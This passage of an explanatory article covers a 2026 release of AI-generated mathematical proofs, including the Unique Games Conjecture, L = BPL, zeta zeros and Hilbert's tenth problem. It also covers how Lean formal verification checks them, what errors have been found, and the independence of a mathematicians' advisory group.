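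The nearest substitute is a list of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Leech and colleagues count 90 of these among the model's apparent proofs, and consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal. If the model tried all 500, it solved 18% of them; if it tried fewer, its success rate was higher. Surprisingly, its rate on these problems was at least 1.9 times its rate on the 4,000 overall. OpenAI may have put more effort into famous problems, and it said that at least one of the most important results did not come from its standard procedure. Famous problems also have a larger literature for a model to draw on. But mathematicians might choose a different 500 than the AI systems did.

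A solution to a famous problem can also add little to existing methods. Xie looked for new lemmas, constructions and techniques in the 38 prominent results, using a separate AI reading of each one and a comparison with earlier work. Several, including the Unique Games proof, appeared to contain a new idea. In many others, the model combined known tools or applied an established method in a new setting. Some arguments repeated earlier work without citing it. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of the largest advances in modern geometry.

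These judgements are provisional because Xie's literature searches were incomplete and the survey covers only a tenth of the release. Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to work out which proofs contain important new ideas.

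## What do the most important results say?

Specialists began picking out the most important of the 372 results within hours. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, started with the Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Both theorems concern what computers can do with limited time or memory. A step towards the Riemann hypothesis especially astonished number theorists. The release also includes a proof that no computer program can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expected some uses to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas.

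### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a puzzle in which every variable takes one of k labels and every constraint links two variables. For each label given to either variable, the constraint allows exactly one label for the other, so each constraint is a permutation of the labels.

In a small example, three variables, A, B and C, each get one of the labels 1, 2 and 3. The first constraint pairs A = 1 with B = 2, A = 2 with B = 3, and A = 3 with B = 1. The second pairs B = 1 with C = 1, B = 2 with C = 3, and B = 3 with C = 2. The third requires A and C to have the same label.

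| Label of A | B must be | So C must be | Third constraint requires C to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only A = 2 satisfies all three constraints. If the third constraint instead pairs A = 1 with C = 1, A = 2 with C = 3, and A = 3 with C = 2, the best choice satisfies only two of the three.

The table also shows how to find a perfect solution to a game of any size. The method is to pick a variable, try each of its labels, and follow the constraints from there. This can fail when even the best labelling breaks a few constraints, because following one broken constraint gives the wrong label to everything that depends on it. If a random 1% of the constraints are broken, a chain of 500 constraints has less than a 1% chance of avoiding them all.

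Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that no fast method can handle this, where "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The conjecture uses the idea of an NP-hard problem. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including many problems in scheduling and design. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for NP-hard problems exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

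OpenAI's abstract, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* reproduces, states the theorem for every ε and δ between 0 and 1/2. For each such pair there is a fixed number of labels k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish between two kinds of game:

- games in which some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints
- games in which no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ.

If ε and δ are both 1%, for example, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which 99% of the constraints can be satisfied from one in which at most 1% can. Such a game needs at least 100 labels, because choosing at random among k labels satisfies 1/k of the constraints on average.

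The proof translates 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-hard, into unique games. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. The translation turns a solvable formula into a game in which almost all the conditions can hold at once, and an unsolvable formula into a game in which only a small fraction can. A fast method for telling the two kinds of game apart would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

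By 2018, mathematicians had proved a weaker result by studying 2-to-1 games, in which two labels on one side of a constraint match each label on the other. Turning these into unique games preserves only about half of the satisfied constraints. As *UG-Hardness to NP-Hardness by Losing Half* (2022) explains, this work therefore proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games that are about 50% solvable from those that are almost unsolvable. OpenAI's theorem raises the 50% to any percentage below 100%.

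Dor Minzer, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who contributed to the earlier work, was still trying to get further when OpenAI finished. On September 11, friends began texting him rumours that the company had a proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Minzer and two doctoral students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had proved a related conjecture about 4-to-1 games a few months earlier but were still writing it up. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that they posted a 95-page paper on September 14, noting that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not yet what they wanted.

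Their theorem implies that even when three colours are enough to colour the nodes of a network so that no two linked nodes match, finding such a colouring with 100 colours, or any other fixed number, is NP-hard. OpenAI's release includes a stronger result about 2-to-1 games. Its Unique Games manuscript is dated September 23, but the rumours suggest that the model had found the proof, or much of it, nearly two weeks earlier.

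### What the theorem means for Max-Cut

The best-known consequence concerns Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, at most two of the three links can run between the groups, and in a ring of five nodes, at most four of the five can. Max-Cut is a unique game with two labels, in which every constraint requires the two ends of a link to have different labels.

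Tossing a coin to choose each node's group cuts half the links on average. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a much better method. It represents each node as an arrow of length one and arranges the arrows so that linked nodes point as far apart as possible. It then splits the arrows into two groups by slicing through the centre in a random direction.

If the arrows for two linked nodes are at an angle θ, the link adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to the score that the algorithm maximises. The slice separates the two nodes with probability θ/π, with θ in radians. The ratio of these quantities is

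(θ/π) ÷ ((1 − cos θ)/2),

which is never below about 0.878, its value when θ is about 134 degrees. The total score is at least as large as the best possible cut, so on average the algorithm achieves at least 87.8% of the best cut.

In the ring of five, the best arrangement puts neighbouring arrows 144 degrees apart. Each link then scores 0.905, for a total of 4.52, and the slice separates each pair of neighbours with probability 0.8. That gives an average of four cut links, which is the best possible.

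Nobody had improved the guarantee of 0.878 since 1995, but mathematicians had proved only that beating 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. In 2004, Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed how the Unique Games Conjecture could close the gap, assuming a statement about voting. Mossel, O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz soon proved that statement.

Their method turns a unique game with k labels into a network. It replaces each variable with 2^k nodes, one for every string of k plus and minus signs. For three labels there are eight strings, from +++ to −−−. Dividing a variable's strings by their second sign gives it label 2. Each sign flips with probability 0.845 from one end of a link to the other, so linked strings usually differ in most places. When a link joins strings for different variables, the constraints determine which positions in the two strings correspond.

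If the labels satisfy nearly all the constraints, this division cuts about 84.5% of the links. A division that does not come from a good labelling must depend a little on many signs, for example by putting a string in the first group if it has more pluses than minuses. The theorem about voting shows that such a division cuts at most about 74.2% of the links.

Suppose the resulting network has a million links. If the game is almost solvable, some cut contains about 845,000 of them, and if it is almost unsolvable, no cut contains more than about 742,000. An algorithm that always achieved 90% of the best cut would find at least 760,000 links in the first case, which is impossible in the second, so it could distinguish the two kinds of game, which is NP-hard. The same argument rules out any guarantee above about 87.8%, the ratio of 742,000 to 845,000.

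OpenAI also published a direct proof of this limit that doesn't use the Unique Games theorem, so an error in one would not necessarily affect the other. Another direct proof covers Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every link. A simple method finds a set at most twice as large as the smallest one, and the new theorem shows that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

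The Unique Games theorem explains why researchers had failed to find better fast algorithms for many such problems. Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008 that, if the conjecture is true, a standard method similar to Goemans and Williamson's gives the best guarantee any fast algorithm can achieve for every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints of a given kind as possible. Researchers no longer need to look for a slightly better fast algorithm for each of these problems, unless they expect P to equal NP.

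### A new code

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She never doubted that it was true, though many of her colleagues did. Aaronson published text messages she sent him on the night of the release, in which she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

A code here is a way to write down a label so that a computer can check it by looking at only a few places. The Max-Cut argument uses the long code, which writes label 2 as a list of the second signs of all 2^k strings. The noise test compares the entries for two strings that differ by random flips. Other researchers had developed a more compact version, the short code. Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's model used neither code, and called its recursive construction "alien craziness".

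Her judgement is worth taking seriously because she knew the existing approaches well, and Xie's survey also found what appeared to be a new idea in the proof. But her judgement was a first impression of a paper she described as "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She had to ask Astra how well the noise test works, and Astra combined statements from across the manuscript to answer. The paper also mentioned earlier work without explaining how it avoided results that seemed to rule out such an approach. She still suspected that a more natural proof might exist, using a code based on half-spaces.

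### NP-hardness after October 26

The theorem is somewhat less informative about running time than when it was published, because on October 26 OpenAI published a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed constant greater than zero.

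Computer scientists often used the hypothesis to turn NP-hardness into a specific estimate of running time. For example, if a translation turned a formula with n variables into a game of size N = n³, the hypothesis implied that solving the game took at least about 2^(cN^(1/3)) steps. That conclusion no longer follows. Beating 0.878 for Max-Cut still takes more than polynomial time unless P equals NP, but it may take much less time than people had assumed.

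### L = BPL

The theorem L = BPL concerns computers with very little memory. Such a computer can read an input of size n but not change it, and its working memory is limited to a fixed multiple of log n bits, which is only enough to store a few positions in the input. If the input describes a maze with a billion junctions, the computer needs 30 bits to record where it is, but would need a billion bits to mark every junction it has visited.

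L is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with so little memory. BPL is the set it can solve with the same memory if it can also toss coins. The computer must finish within a polynomial number of steps and give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. Repeating the calculation and taking the majority answer makes errors less likely. RL, which lies between L and BPL, allows a wrong answer only when the correct answer is yes.

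A maze shows why coin tosses might help. A person with chalk can mark each junction and explore the maze systematically. Without chalk, a person who follows a fixed rule, such as always turning left, may go round in circles. Someone who picks a random passage at every junction will eventually leave any such circle, and has to remember only the current junction and the number of steps so far.

In 1979, five computer scientists led by Romas Aleliunas proved that a random walk through a connected maze with n junctions and m two-way passages visits every junction within 2m(n − 1) steps on average. With 1,000 junctions and 1,500 passages, that is about 3 million steps. A walk of 6 million steps therefore finds the exit at least half the time, and the chance that ten such walks in a row all miss it is less than 1 in 1,000.

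| | Chalk marks | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the current junction | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Memory for marks or a step counter | 1,000 bits | 26 bits |
| Chance of missing the exit | None | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

In 2005, Omer Reingold found a way to explore any maze with two-way passages without coin tosses, using only enough memory to store a few positions. But the question remained open for other problems that a computer can solve with coin tosses and very little memory.

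According to OpenAI's theorem, if an algorithm can solve a problem reliably using random choices and logarithmic memory, another algorithm can solve it without randomness, using at most a constant factor more memory. The second algorithm may take much longer, but it still finishes in a polynomial number of steps.

It does not solve every maze. Suppose a maze has 30 junctions in a line, each with two one-way doors, one leading forward and one back to the start. A random walker has to choose the right door 30 times in a row, which takes about 2 billion steps on average. Each additional junction roughly doubles the time, so a random walk is inefficient here. The theorem does not show whether a computer with so little memory can solve all mazes of this kind.

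Before October, the best methods for removing randomness needed more memory than OpenAI's. Around 1990, Noam Nisan showed how to stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that works as well as real coin tosses for a computer with little memory. The computer can then try every seed and take the majority answer. For an input of size n, Nisan's seeds are about (log n)² bits long, so simply trying them all requires that much memory. In the 1990s, Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou reduced the requirement to about (log n)^1.5. For an input of a billion items, ignoring constant factors, Nisan's method needs 900 bits, Saks and Zhou's needs 164, and OpenAI's needs 30.

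Few specialists expected the result to be false. Aaronson called it one of the great conjectures about removing randomness, but wrote that its truth "was never in serious doubt" and that a whole group of researchers had focused on proving it. Reingold joked that he had said nothing when AI came for Navier–Stokes, because he never worked on it, but realised that things were serious when it came for RL and L. Both men were commenting on the theorem's importance, not the originality of its proof. Researchers had barely improved on the methods of the 1990s in 25 years, so the model probably needed at least one new idea, though it could have got one by combining existing techniques.

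### A step towards the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

which also equals a product with one factor for each prime. The sum makes sense when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and a standard method extends the function to almost all other values of s. Riemann was interested in its zeros, the values of s for which ζ(s) = 0. Apart from some easy ones at negative even numbers, they all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. He conjectured that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is exactly 1/2.

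The zeros matter because each one adds a wave-like term to the formula for the number of primes below x. A zero with real part β produces a wave whose height is roughly x^β. The zeros furthest to the right therefore determine how much the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate.

The model's 199-page manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros in the strip are symmetrical about its centre line, so none of them has a real part below 1/8 either. Leech and colleagues point out that this rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip, whereas mathematicians could previously rule them out only in a narrowing sliver at its edge.

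| Date | Where mathematicians had excluded zeros | Maximum error in the prediction for primes below x |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | On the edge of the strip | Smaller than the prediction, but not by any fixed power of x |
| 1958 | In a sliver that narrows with height | Smaller still, but not by any fixed power of x |
| October 2026 | Real part above 7/8 | About x^(7/8) |
| November 2026 | Real part above 1/2 | About x^(1/2) |

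There are about 5 × 10^77 primes up to x = 10^80. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the October theorem limits the error to about 10^70, or one part in 50 million. The Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^40.

The theorem also applies to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that number theorists use to count primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37, … . If these functions had zeros very close to the edge of the strip, known as Siegel zeros, some of these sequences would contain far more or far fewer primes than expected over long ranges. Nobody had been able to rule out Siegel zeros before. Leech and colleagues note that the new result does so as a by-product, and that many theorems no longer need the unproved assumptions they had depended on.

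Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that it stunned leading mathematicians and quotes the number theorist Alex Kontorovich: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". The proof also has a Lean version. Its statement of the theorem is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the original question.

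Specialists were less sure that the method was new. The model proved a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers by removing those with unwanted factors. But Leech and colleagues report that the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They also quote a commenter who rated the originality as "nothing much". Frank Calegari was surprised by how far the argument went, because mathematicians had expected any proof this strong to also settle the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI has said this theorem did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more computing than the average result.

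The theorem was the best of its kind for less than two months. In November, as Aaronson (2026) noted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic published a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which puts the relevant zeros of the zeta function and all Dirichlet L-functions on the centre line. That proof implies everything OpenAI proved about where the zeros lie. The new sieve could still be useful for other questions. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had found one follow-up paper from outside the release and four manuscripts within it that cite the result.

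### Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions

In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether an equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. A computer can look for a solution by trying all possible values, but if there isn't one, it will run forever. Hilbert wanted a method that always stops with the right answer.

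Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no method can decide which equations have solutions in whole numbers, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. They showed that these equations can simulate any computer program. A method for deciding which equations have solutions would therefore also decide which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

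The 1970 proof doesn't settle the same question for fractions. An equation such as 2x = 1 can have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers. Mathematicians hoped to settle the question by finding an equation that has a solution in fractions exactly when one of its variables is a whole number. Adding this equation to any other would restrict the unknowns to whole numbers, so a method that worked for fractions would also work for whole numbers. Nobody found such an equation, and a conjecture by Barry Mazur implies that none exists.

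The model's 62-page proof concludes that no method exists for fractions either. According to Leech and colleagues, it avoids picking out the whole numbers among the fractions. Mathematicians had long considered another approach, building a copy of the whole numbers out of something else.

The equation y² = x³ − 2 shows how such a copy might work. It defines an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which any two solutions in fractions can be combined to give a third. The tangent to the curve at (3, 5) meets it again at (129/100, 383/1000). Changing the sign of y gives (129/100, −383/1000), which mathematicians call twice the original point. Combining that with (3, 5) gives three times the point, and so on. These points can stand for 1, 2, 3 and the other whole numbers.

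Adding whole numbers then corresponds to combining points. Multiplication is much harder to express with equations, and a copy without it cannot imitate every program. The model's proof depends on two other manuscripts. One is about elliptic curves, so the proof may use a copy of this kind. The other is about modularity, a link between equations and highly symmetrical functions. Andrew Wiles used this link to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

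Leech and colleagues quote Aaronson's view that this was arguably the biggest open problem of its kind. Its solution was less certain than the one about the zeta function because, on October 10, they described both supporting manuscripts as unconfirmed. If the proof holds, its strategy of working around the missing equation is a real departure from the most obvious approach, though mathematicians had already used elliptic curves to settle Hilbert's problem for many other number systems.

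### Old tools in new places

Specialists did not always see the reuse of known ideas as a weakness. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts about a trick he had used successfully in several unexpected places. It replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat up close) with an object from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave over long periods). He had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert then extended their work.

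Sauer found both papers in the model's solutions to two problems that he wrote "could not be farther apart". He recognised the main tool as his own but still called the solutions "deeply creative", because he had not expected the tool to work on those problems. Someone looking only for new techniques might have classed the proofs as applications of an existing method.

All these opinions date from the first days after the release. Aaronson wrote on October 7 that almost all of the proofs, even those with a Lean certificate, had apparently not yet been understood by any human.

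## How have the proofs been checked?

By October 10, Lean had checked complete proofs of about four in ten of the October results, and people had studied only a handful closely. The two kinds of checking catch different mistakes.

### How Lean checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 5, for example, has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions, or terms, of that type. To prove a theorem, one writes a term of the right type. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

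```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. P and Q are any two propositions, h is a proof of "P and Q", and the conclusion, just before the := sign, is "Q and P". The second line is the proof. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, with a proof of P first and a proof of Q second. The term makes a new pair from the second half of h followed by the first. That pair has the type Q ∧ P, so Lean accepts it. If the new pair kept the original order, it would have a proof of P where the type needs a proof of Q, and Lean would reject the theorem.

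Hardly anyone writes a long proof this way. People and AI models mostly use short commands, such as one that simplifies both sides of an equation, and Lean's software turns these into terms. That software is large and probably has bugs, but they rarely matter because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks each step of the finished term against a fixed set of rules. The rules are the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

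The kernel could have a bug too, so programmers have written independent kernels, and a false proof would have to pass all of them. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article on OpenAI's August release, lists an independent kernel among the checks that anyone can repeat.

### What the kernel can't check

The kernel can establish that a term proves a statement. People still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended.

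Subtraction is a common trap in Lean. The natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negatives, but Lean's subtraction must return a natural number for every pair of them, so it sets 2 − 3 equal to 0. In ordinary arithmetic, the equation x² − x³ = 0 has two solutions, 0 and 1. With Lean's natural numbers, every x is a solution, because x³ is never smaller than x². A model searching for a third solution could return x = 2, since 4 − 8 = 0 in Lean, and the kernel would correctly accept it.

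A slip like this matters when it makes the model's task easier. If someone is trying to prove a conjecture and accidentally writes down a false version, they won't find a proof and will eventually notice the error. But if they are trying to disprove it, the same slip gives them an easy counterexample to the wrong statement. The October release includes 78 counterexamples, so their formal statements deserve especially careful reading.

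The formal statement of OpenAI's theorem on the zeta function is only nine lines long, but its truth depends on a convention in Mathlib, the Lean community's standard library. The true zeta function becomes infinite at s = 1, but Lean needs some value there, and Mathlib uses one of about −0.98. If the library's developers had chosen 0 instead, s = 1 would count as a zero with real part above 7/8, and the formal theorem would be false.

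The Unique Games theorem takes much more work to state, because Mathlib's users have to agree on definitions of a game, a fast translation and NP-hardness. The number of labels also has to stay fixed while the games grow. A version that let the number of labels grow too would be weaker, although it might look almost the same.

Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. The statements may be correct, but large-scale formalisation by AI had gone badly before. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reports that a May paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors.

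### Axioms, gaps and challenge files

Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem takes for granted. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, and an unfamiliar fourth may be an unproved assumption. The placeholder "sorry" also appears in this list, even if it is in a minor step several files away. The list also shows any use of native_decide, which settles a step by running compiled code. This is fast, but the reader then has to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

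Another program, Comparator, makes it easier to check what the statement means. It compares two files, a short "challenge" and the full proof. The challenge contains the definitions and the theorem, with "sorry" instead of a proof. For the example above, it would be the first line followed by "sorry". Comparator checks that the full proof proves exactly the theorem in the challenge and uses only the permitted axioms. A specialist can then read the challenge and ignore thousands of lines of proof.

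The check is much more reliable when someone other than the prover writes the challenge. A model that writes both files can make the same mistake in each, and Comparator will still report a match.

OpenAI's August release included a guide of this kind, a file called formalization.yaml. According to noze, it lists twelve main theorems, with each one's Lean name, the file containing it and the axioms it uses. A reader can then compare twelve statements with the literature instead of 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so the reviewer was an AI agent. The Advisory Group later asked AI companies to supply a formalization.yaml and a challenge file.

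### How much of the October release has a formal proof?

Published counts of the formal proofs disagree. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, have a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine wrote in November that about a third of the results had come with formal proofs on October 6. *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), by the French news site Actu Alt Plus, counted formal proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%.

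Most of the disagreement is probably about whether to count results or manuscripts. A family of manuscripts may have only one formal proof, that of its main theorem. If the French site's 162 formal proofs belong to 162 different results, they cover 44% of the results, close to the 42% from Leech and colleagues. If the 42% is instead a share of manuscripts, it amounts to about 300 manuscripts. On any of these counts, more than half of the release had no complete formal proof in its first week.

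OpenAI warns in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as the *OpenAI Math Collection* notes. In its October post, OpenAI promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them, so the share of results with formal proofs has probably risen since.

Formal checking should also be getting easier. In early September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing about 13 million lines of code. Quanta Magazine reports that experts were satisfied with the result, and that by November 9 the company could do the same job in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math then formalised several large bodies of work, including the Stacks Project, an enormous open-source textbook of algebraic geometry.

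These libraries matter for OpenAI's results because research papers rarely prove everything from scratch. If a paper cites a theorem that nobody has formalised in Lean, someone has to formalise that theorem first or assume it. A proof that assumes such theorems is still useful, as long as readers know which ones they are. In early October, a difficult paper could reasonably lack a formal proof, but that is harder to justify now, at least in fields that the new libraries cover.

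### Who has read the proofs?

Specialists responded within a day or two, mostly with first impressions. Proofs and Prompts described its collection of more than a hundred reactions as a snapshot of the community's "gut feeling". Frank Calegari published a short digest of some of the results on October 8. Neither the collection nor the digest replaces a referee's line-by-line report.

The outside attention so far has gone mainly to the famous results.

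| Result | Outside checking and study |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (September) | Two papers explaining the construction and a simplified proof from Fudan University |
| No zeta zeros above 7/8 (October) | A repeat of the Lean check and a follow-up paper |
| Unique Games Conjecture (October) | A first reading by Dana Moshkovitz, with help from Astra |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (October) | Two supporting manuscripts still unconfirmed on October 10 |
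| Sofic groups (August) | Readings by Francesco Fournier-Facio and Andreas Thom, who questioned its novelty and origin |

The Navier–Stokes proof has been checked the most thoroughly. Mathematicians who simplify a proof this long have to work out which parts are necessary, so they are likely to find any serious gap. The zeta theorem also follows from Anthropic's later proof, so it would be true even if OpenAI's argument had a gap.

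There is no sign of comparable work on most of the other results. OpenAI said it would pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on the major ones, which should give some of them the kind of scrutiny a seminar provides. Journal review is harder, because a referee who gets stuck writes to the author with questions, and many of these manuscripts have no human author who could answer. Mathematicians can still write their own versions and submit those.

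Some people are trying to organise the checking in public. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a website where people can post AI-generated proofs for others to correct, simplify or vouch for. Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, has posted AI-written papers there that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of open problems in group theory. He hadn't checked every detail, and wrote that this was partly the point of the experiment. He added that it would also be useful if someone found a mistake or discovered that a result was already known.

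But such a forum can't create more specialists. An obscure result may have only a handful of qualified readers, and they have their own work to do. The forum could at least spare them from checking a proof that a colleague has already found to be wrong.

### Errors found so far

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen in the first days. Together these make up 2.4% of the release. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal in frontier research.

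They are probably right, but 2.4% is a minimum. It counts only the mistakes found within a few days, when hardly anyone had read most of the papers. Checking every line reveals more errors in human mathematics too. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, about two per paper, while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. All were minor and correctable. Nobody has yet checked OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts as carefully, so their error rate is unknown.

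Lean catches mistakes like the sign error that led to the three withdrawals. A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a long calculation, particularly if the conclusion seems plausible, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the step.

The theorem on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other manuscripts, so it is less secure than a theorem proved in a single paper of the same quality. If each of the three manuscripts has a 95% chance of being correct and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is about 86% (0.95³). A complete Lean proof that included all three would remove most of that doubt.

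Lean cannot detect missing citations or show that a result is already known. Specialists recognised the uncredited ideas in two of the August papers, and Xie found more in the October release. OpenAI committed to improving citations and exposition in future releases.

Citation errors will also probably take longer to find than mathematical ones. Anyone patient enough to redo a calculation can find a sign error, but a reader can notice an uncredited idea only if they know the paper it came from, which may be in a different field and use different terminology.

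### Revising and citing the manuscripts

OpenAI says its GitHub repository has protocols for revising and citing the papers. Each manuscript has a folder labelled with its title and a date, and a public history file records withdrawals and repairs. Citations should include the date as well as the title, because a later version may contain a different argument. One of the two papers behind the theorem on Hilbert's tenth problem is dated October 7, the day after the release, so OpenAI had probably already revised it.

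GitHub keeps earlier versions of a file, so readers can see what changed, but the owner of a repository can rewrite its history or delete it. Mathematicians often build on papers that are decades old, so they need to know that a cited version will still exist. The Advisory Group wanted the manuscripts in a scholarly repository outside any AI company's control, and OpenAI said it was still looking into community-hosted alternatives.

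### Correct, new and understood

In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of OpenAI's August result on quantum games, showing that the chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls at least polynomially with the number of copies. The exponential version remained one of his favourite problems until OpenAI settled it. A researcher at the company sent him the write-up, but a couple of days later he hadn't had time to look at it.

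In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed that the proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version, but he expected to need time to digest it. He was pleased that it began where his own paper had stopped. It got past the limits of his method with techniques that he thought specialists in other fields probably already knew, at least collectively. He found the model's account of its reasoning "interesting but opaque".

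Yuen could therefore accept the theorem before he understood the proof, and judge how it related to earlier work before he had checked the proof. A Lean proof justifies accepting the theorem, but it doesn't show why his own method had failed or whether the new one would work on another problem. Trombetti makes the same distinction, pointing out that the most valuable part of a paper is sometimes an argument on page twelve that someone reads and later uses in a completely different context.

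In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, and that authors remain responsible for a paper's claims even after a computer has checked them. The participants also wanted universities to give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. Doing this for the proofs in the October release that Lean has already verified could take years.

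## What is the Advisory Group, and how independent is it?

The Advisory Group consists of nine senior mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay and have no authority over them. The group controls its own membership and can criticise companies in public, but it relies on those companies for most of what it knows about their unpublished work.

In early August, before the group existed, leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to discuss what people would do if AI far surpassed them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession* (2026). After the Fields medallists' statement in September, the company approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board.

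They formed an independent group instead. Melanie Matchett Wood told The Harvard Crimson that it would be in a much better position to serve mathematicians. According to AGMAI, the people OpenAI had approached then invited the others. If OpenAI began looking for advisers only after the medallists' statement, the process took at most ten days.

OpenAI had some influence over who joined, because it chose the first people and they chose the rest. The group's announcement does not identify which members OpenAI approached. One of the nine members found how the group formed confusing, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI залучила незалежну групу математиків* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge.

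### The nine members

| Member | Main fields | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| François Charles | Algebraic geometry and number theory | École normale supérieure, Paris |
| Camillo De Lellis | Differential equations and geometric measure theory | Institute for Advanced Study; Gran Sasso Science Institute, Italy |
| Timothy Gowers | Combinatorics and functional analysis | Collège de France; Cambridge |
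| Martin Hairer | Probability and equations with random noise | EPFL, Switzerland; Imperial College London |
| Nikhil Srivastava | Theoretical computer science and linear algebra | University of California, Berkeley; Simons Institute |
| Ulrike Tillmann | Topology | Oxford; Isaac Newton Institute, Cambridge |
| Ravi Vakil | Algebraic geometry | Stanford |
| Edward Witten | Mathematical physics | Institute for Advanced Study |
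| Melanie Matchett Wood | Number theory | Harvard |

Gowers, Hairer and Witten have each won the Fields Medal. Vakil is president of the American Mathematical Society, but the group lists only Stanford as his affiliation, so he presumably does not represent the society in the group.

Hairer and De Lellis both signed the Fields medallists' statement, although some press coverage named De Lellis as the only member who had. Hairer also helped to write it. He refers to what "we conclude" in the statement, and Tao wrote that it grew out of discussions among the 25 original signatories, all of them medallists. De Lellis has never won the medal, so he must have signed after the 25 opened the statement to everyone else.

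The members hold different views of AI companies. Gowers, who had free early access to OpenAI's models, had publicly declined to sign the statement. In May, he and Wood were among nine mathematicians who signed a companion paper to OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. Such contact doesn't necessarily make someone lenient. Wood, for example, criticised the missing citations in that result.

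Hairer acknowledged that the nine are not a representative sample of mathematicians. They all work at prominent institutions in the United States or western Europe, and none is a student or a recent graduate, although the medallists expected students to lose the most. No mathematical society elected or appointed them, so the group doesn't have authority to speak for the profession, even though it is independent of OpenAI. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration, but the group has not claimed any comparable mandate.

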